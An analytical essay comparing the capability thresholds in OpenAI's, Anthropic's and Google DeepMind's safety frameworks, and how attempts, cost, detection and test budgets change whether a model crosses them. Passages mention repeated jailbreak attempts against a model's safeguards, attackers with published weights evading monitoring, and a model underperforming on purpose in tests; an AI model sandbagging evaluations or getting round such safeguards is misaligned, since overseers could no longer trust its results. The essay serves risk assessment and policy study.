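A test of hacking or biology skills matters most when the result changes what a developer does. The largest AI companies have written safety frameworks that name the dangerous abilities they look for and the protections they will add if a model has them. A capability threshold is the level of ability that calls for stronger protections. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a framework, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

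### What each threshold compares a model with

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels. A model at the High level makes a known kind of severe harm much more likely, so OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of threat, so OpenAI must have safeguards during development. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

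Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) pairs each threshold with the protections Anthropic plans and with stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry. Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. The table lists them as of version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025. Version 3.1, from April 2026, merged the areas of AI research and misaligned models, as *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains.

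| Developer and area | Compared with | Time, money, attempts or compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, High | Novices with unlimited use of the tools of 2021 | None |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical | An expert without the model, or no people at all | None |
| OpenAI, hacking, High | The present limits on running attacks at scale | None |
| OpenAI, hacking, Critical | No human group; the model must break into well-protected systems unaided | None |
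| OpenAI, AI research, High | OpenAI's researchers in 2024, as if each gained a good mid-career engineer as an assistant | None |
| OpenAI, AI research, Critical | The best research scientists, or the pace of progress in 2024 | For pace: one-fifth of the wall-clock time, kept up for several months |
| Anthropic, biology, known weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | None |
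| Anthropic, biology, new weapons | One of a few hundred leading specialists | The team using the model might have millions of dollars |
| Anthropic, hacking | No threshold | |
| Anthropic, AI research | Its entire research staff, or the past rate of progress | Up to five times the staff's cost, or two years' progress in one |
| Google DeepMind, biology | Attackers with low to medium resources, without the model | None beyond that description |
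| Google DeepMind, hacking | What attackers can do without the model | None |
| Google DeepMind, AI research | Any of Google's AI research teams, or the historical pace of progress | For teams: roughly the same total cost |

None of these thresholds specifies a number of attempts or an amount of inference compute. Only the thresholds for AI research, which address the risk that models will replace researchers or speed up their work, include precise limits on time and money. For example, if Anthropic's research staff cost $200 million a year, models that could do all their work for up to $1 billion would cross its threshold.

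Several thresholds use a baseline from a fixed year. OpenAI compares novices who have a model with novices who have the tools of 2021, and Anthropic compares a team using a model to develop new weapons with a team that has only the best AI of 2023. A baseline that moved with each release could hide a large change. If each of ten successive models made a novice 10% more likely to succeed than the one before, no single release would look alarming, but after the tenth the novice's chances would be 2.6 times what they were at the start. The laboratory trial with novices made a comparison similar to OpenAI's, because its control group had the internet but no language models.

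For AI research, the past rate of progress is harder to pin down. OpenAI uses the step from its model o1 to its successor o3 as an example. A model would be Critical if it caused steps of that size to take 4 weeks instead of 20 for several months in a row. Anthropic requires only a doubling of the pace, but measures it against both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models. If computing power and better algorithms together normally give a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the pace means two such gains in one year, or 81-fold.

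In July 2026 Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made research much faster than it would otherwise be, but other obstacles grew and the overall pace of progress stayed constant. This is because the threshold is meant to catch progress that keeps accelerating. Someone who compared a year of constant progress with the same year without AI would still conclude that AI had made a dramatic difference. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

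### Whether practice should be matched

None of the thresholds requires the AI and humans to have had equal practice. A simple argument for omitting this requirement is that harm depends on what the finished system can do, the developer has already paid for the training, and copies cost little.

The point about harm is mostly right, since a hospital that loses its records to ransomware is no better off if the model behind the attack needed a million practice runs. But a model's abilities can grow after its developer finishes training it. Users can build a better harness, and the best models now improve with practice during use, as they do in *Earthborne Rangers*. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, attackers can train it further themselves. OpenAI's framework therefore calls for tests that include extra training when the company plans to release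 the weights. Harm also depends on the people using the model, since a novice may be unable to carry out good advice.

The assumption that training is already paid for holds for an ordinary user, but not for a developer deciding whether to build the next model, or for criminals who can't get past a model's safeguards and would have to train their own. It also fits automated AI research poorly, because the feared outcome there is a rapid series of new models, and someone has to pay to train each one.

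Copying a model costs almost nothing, but running each copy costs money, as OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem showed. An attacker needs either suitable hardware or an account with a company that has it, and the company can limit how much the account uses.

A narrower version of the argument still holds after these corrections. A model's extra practice compared with people gives a developer no reason to exempt it from a threshold, but the developer does have a reason to consider how much each use costs.

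Practice still matters for predicting how a model will do on tasks it wasn't trained for. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing programs that exploit known security flaws. Because Astra's training data might have included those flaws, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws, made public more recently, in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test while writing far less text, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. The second test is better evidence about real attacks, where the valuable flaws are unpublished.

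Sample efficiency matters even more when the target is unusual. Suppose a water company runs control software that few others use. A model that needs thousands of practice runs on each kind of software poses little threat to the company, while one that can learn from a manual and a few trials might break in. Two models with the same score on familiar systems could therefore pose very different risks. Testing both on an unfamiliar system, with the same limited amount of practice, could reveal the difference.

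The cost of running a model determines who can use an ability and how often. At the median prices in AISI's Zero Energy test, $15,000 would pay for 34 runs of GPT-6 Astra or 89 of GPT-6.2 Astra. Both models succeeded in every completed run, so the lower price mainly means more attacks for the same money. OpenAI considers cost when it chooses which areas to track, but its thresholds don't include a price. One of its criteria for tracking an area is that the harm wasn't already possible with older tools at the same scale, by the same kind of attacker or for the same cost.

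### One model under four rules

Suppose a developer sets its hacking threshold at a 50% chance of breaking into a particular well-protected network. A human specialist who has trained on 300 practice networks reaches that chance in 40 hours, for $2,400. The developer's model has trained on millions of practice networks and succeeds in 2% of its attempts, each of which takes 10 hours and costs $100. The attempts are independent and the attacker can tell when one has worked, so the formula for repeated attempts from the programming contests applies, and *n* attempts give a 1 − 0.98<sup>*n*</sup> chance of at least one success.

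For comparison, the developer trains an experimental version on only 300 networks, and this version succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. The most likely attacker is a small group with $15,000.

| Rule | What the model gets | Chance of breaking in | Crosses the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal practice | The experimental version, one attempt | 0.1% | No |
| Equal wall-clock time, one copy | 40 hours, 4 attempts | 8% | No |
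| Equal wall-clock time, ten copies | 40 hours, 40 attempts | 55% | Yes |
| Equal money | $2,400, 24 attempts | 38% | No |
| Attacker's likely budget | $15,000, 150 attempts | 95% | Yes |

The model reaches the threshold at 35 attempts, which cost $3,500. Matching practice is the least useful comparison here, because it describes a version of the model that no attacker will use. Matching wall-clock time gives no answer until someone decides how many copies of the model may run. Matching money shows that the specialist is better value at $2,400, which would interest a company hiring someone to test its security. But an attacker can spend more than a specialist's fee, and may not be able to hire a specialist at all.

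A tester who gave the model one 40-hour session would therefore report an 8% chance and might call it safe, although the likely attackers could almost certainly break in. Removing the limit causes the opposite error. Suppose a weaker model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, at the same price per attempt. With an unlimited budget, it crosses the threshold after about 6,900 attempts, which cost roughly $690,000. The group with $15,000 would have a 1.5% chance of breaking in. A developer who reported only that the model had crossed the threshold might lock out thousands of legitimate users to stop an attack that few criminals could pay for.

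Whether $690,000 is unrealistic depends on the threat. A government could easily afford it, and so could the team with millions of dollars that Anthropic imagines in its threshold for new biological weapons. A developer can avoid both errors by testing across a range of budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend, and marking which of those budgets each kind of attacker could afford.

The example is probably too generous to the model, because when one attempt at a real task fails, other attempts often fail too, as they did in METR's tests. Testers can check this by running all 150 attempts.

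### Detection, lost chances and falling prices

The formula also assumes that failure costs an attacker nothing except the price of the attempt. Suppose instead that each failed attempt has a chance *d* of alerting someone who stops the attacker for good, while each attempt succeeds with probability *s*. With unlimited money, the chance of breaking in before being stopped is:

*s* ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *d*)

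With *s* at 2% and *d* at 5%, this is 29%, so the model stays below the 50% threshold however much the attacker spends. It crosses the threshold only if the chance of detection per failure is below about 2%, which is roughly its chance of success. Detection therefore matters most for models that rely on many attempts, and hardly at all for one that usually succeeds the first time.

Both the victim's security staff and the company running the model may notice an attack. OpenAI counts monitoring as a safeguard if it stops malicious users before they do an unacceptable amount of harm. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* predicts that people will probably notice small-scale misuse before anyone attempts it on a large scale, at least when the developer can still withdraw the model. That is reasonable when attackers need an account to use the model, but much less so once they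 have the weights, because they can then practise on a copy of the victim's software without being monitored.

Attackers can also retry against a model's safeguards. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every try had the same 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed within eight tries. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a separate test in which an automated attacker gets *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Released models have further layers of protection, and each attempt gives monitors another chance to flag the account.

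Some attempts can't be repeated. A failed laboratory experiment may use up scarce material and weeks of work, and a failed intrusion may lead the victim to fix the flaw. If the attacker in the example could try only three times, the chance of success would be 6% regardless of budget. For such threats, the average result of a single attempt is more informative than the best of many.

Falling prices help attackers. OpenAI has stated that the cost of a given level of AI ability has fallen about 40-fold a year, as reported in Particle.news' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risk, Outlines Safety Push*. At that rate, the weaker model's $690,000 attack would cost about $17,000 after one year, and the small group could afford it in the thirteenth month. If prices fell only fivefold a year, the group would have to wait almost two and a half years. Either rate may be wrong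 for hacking, and the network's owners could meanwhile use cheaper AI to find and fix their own flaws. Still, a developer has to judge a model by the prices attackers will pay for as long as it is available, which is indefinitely if its weights are published.

### Test budgets and safety margins

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. OpenAI's framework calls for tests that approximate everything the relevant attacker could get out of a model. Testers use the model's highest settings, the best available harness and a version that almost never refuses. Because harnesses keep improving, OpenAI treats any single round of test results as a lower bound on what the model can do. The framework doesn't say how much money, time or computing power the tests should use.

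Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required testers to use 1% of compute for elicitation and leave a sixfold buffer, so that a model should need about six times more scaling to reach the threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced both numbers with a general requirement to match the efforts it expects from attackers, and with informal estimates of how much further progress would add. This brought the policy closer to an attacker's likely budget, since a percentage of the developer's own computing has no fixed relation to what an attacker can spend.

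The numerical requirements had also been hard to meet. Anthropic (2026) lists cases in which it fell short of its first policy. Some tests didn't let the model reason step by step or make several attempts and keep the best. The tests in one area weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and Anthropic's methods couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence. Anthropic judged the resulting risk to be minimal.

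The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, developers should elicit at least as much capability from a model as the relevant attackers could, for example by adjusting inference compute, tools and the harness. Their testers should have enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, though the code doesn't specify how much in dollars or tokens. Developers must also leave a safety margin for abilities the tests missed, improvements after the tests and safeguards that work less well than expected.

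In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the code and a similar law in California. Unlike the *Preparedness Framework*, it relies on legal compute thresholds. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Training compute therefore helps determine which developers must run the tests, but it can't replace the tests, because algorithms keep improving.

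Capability thresholds need a wide safety margin when models improve quickly. GPT-5 scored 27% on one set of hacking exercises in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI responded by planning as though every new model could reach the High level for cybersecurity.

OpenAI was similarly cautious with Astra. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI acted before it had proof. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new monitoring of every Astra run that used tools, which adds about 20% to the inference compute of those runs. OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra was Critical, and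 released it two days later with stronger safeguards.

Google DeepMind builds its margin into the thresholds. In April 2026 it added tracked capability levels, which are below the critical levels in some areas (Google DeepMind, 2025, update to the original announcement). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses a model against both kinds of level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also considers whether the model might have underperformed on purpose, which can make any test budget look sufficient.

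### Why the wording stays flexible

Anthropic says it avoids fixed tests because a test chosen years ahead may miss a new risk or raise an alarm too early, and because its most accurate tests change too often for its board to approve each one in advance. It acknowledges that flexible wording has a drawback, since developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which safety arguments are good enough.

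Flexible wording leaves more to judgement as models approach a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold it used at the time, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. OpenAI also combines test scores with what it calls holistic judgement. It describes Astra as able to find and exploit unknown flaws "with the right tools and access", but doesn't say how much time or money the tests took. Readers therefore can't tell whether the result applies to a small group of criminals or only to a well-funded one.

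The required response when a model crosses a threshold has also become more flexible. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. The current policy commits it to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. Anthropic argues that if only careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace.

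Critics object to how the thresholds are worded and to who interprets them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the tracked levels but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement and has limited accountability to outsiders. The critic of OpenAI's framework calls its High threshold for hacking "pretty vague" and worries about the emphasis on automation, because a model might greatly help human attackers before it could work alone. If a model cut a 40-hour intrusion to 4 hours, a criminal group could attack ten times as many victims while still directing every attack. OpenAI's wording could cover this case, since it includes any model that removes the bottlenecks to large-scale attacks and gives automation as one way of doing so.

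The developers' reasons justify changing the tests, but they don't explain why the attacker's budget is missing. A company could remain free to choose its tests and still state, with each decision about a model, which attacker it had in mind and how much money, how much time and how many attempts it had allowed. OpenAI already counts attempts when it tests Astra's safeguards.
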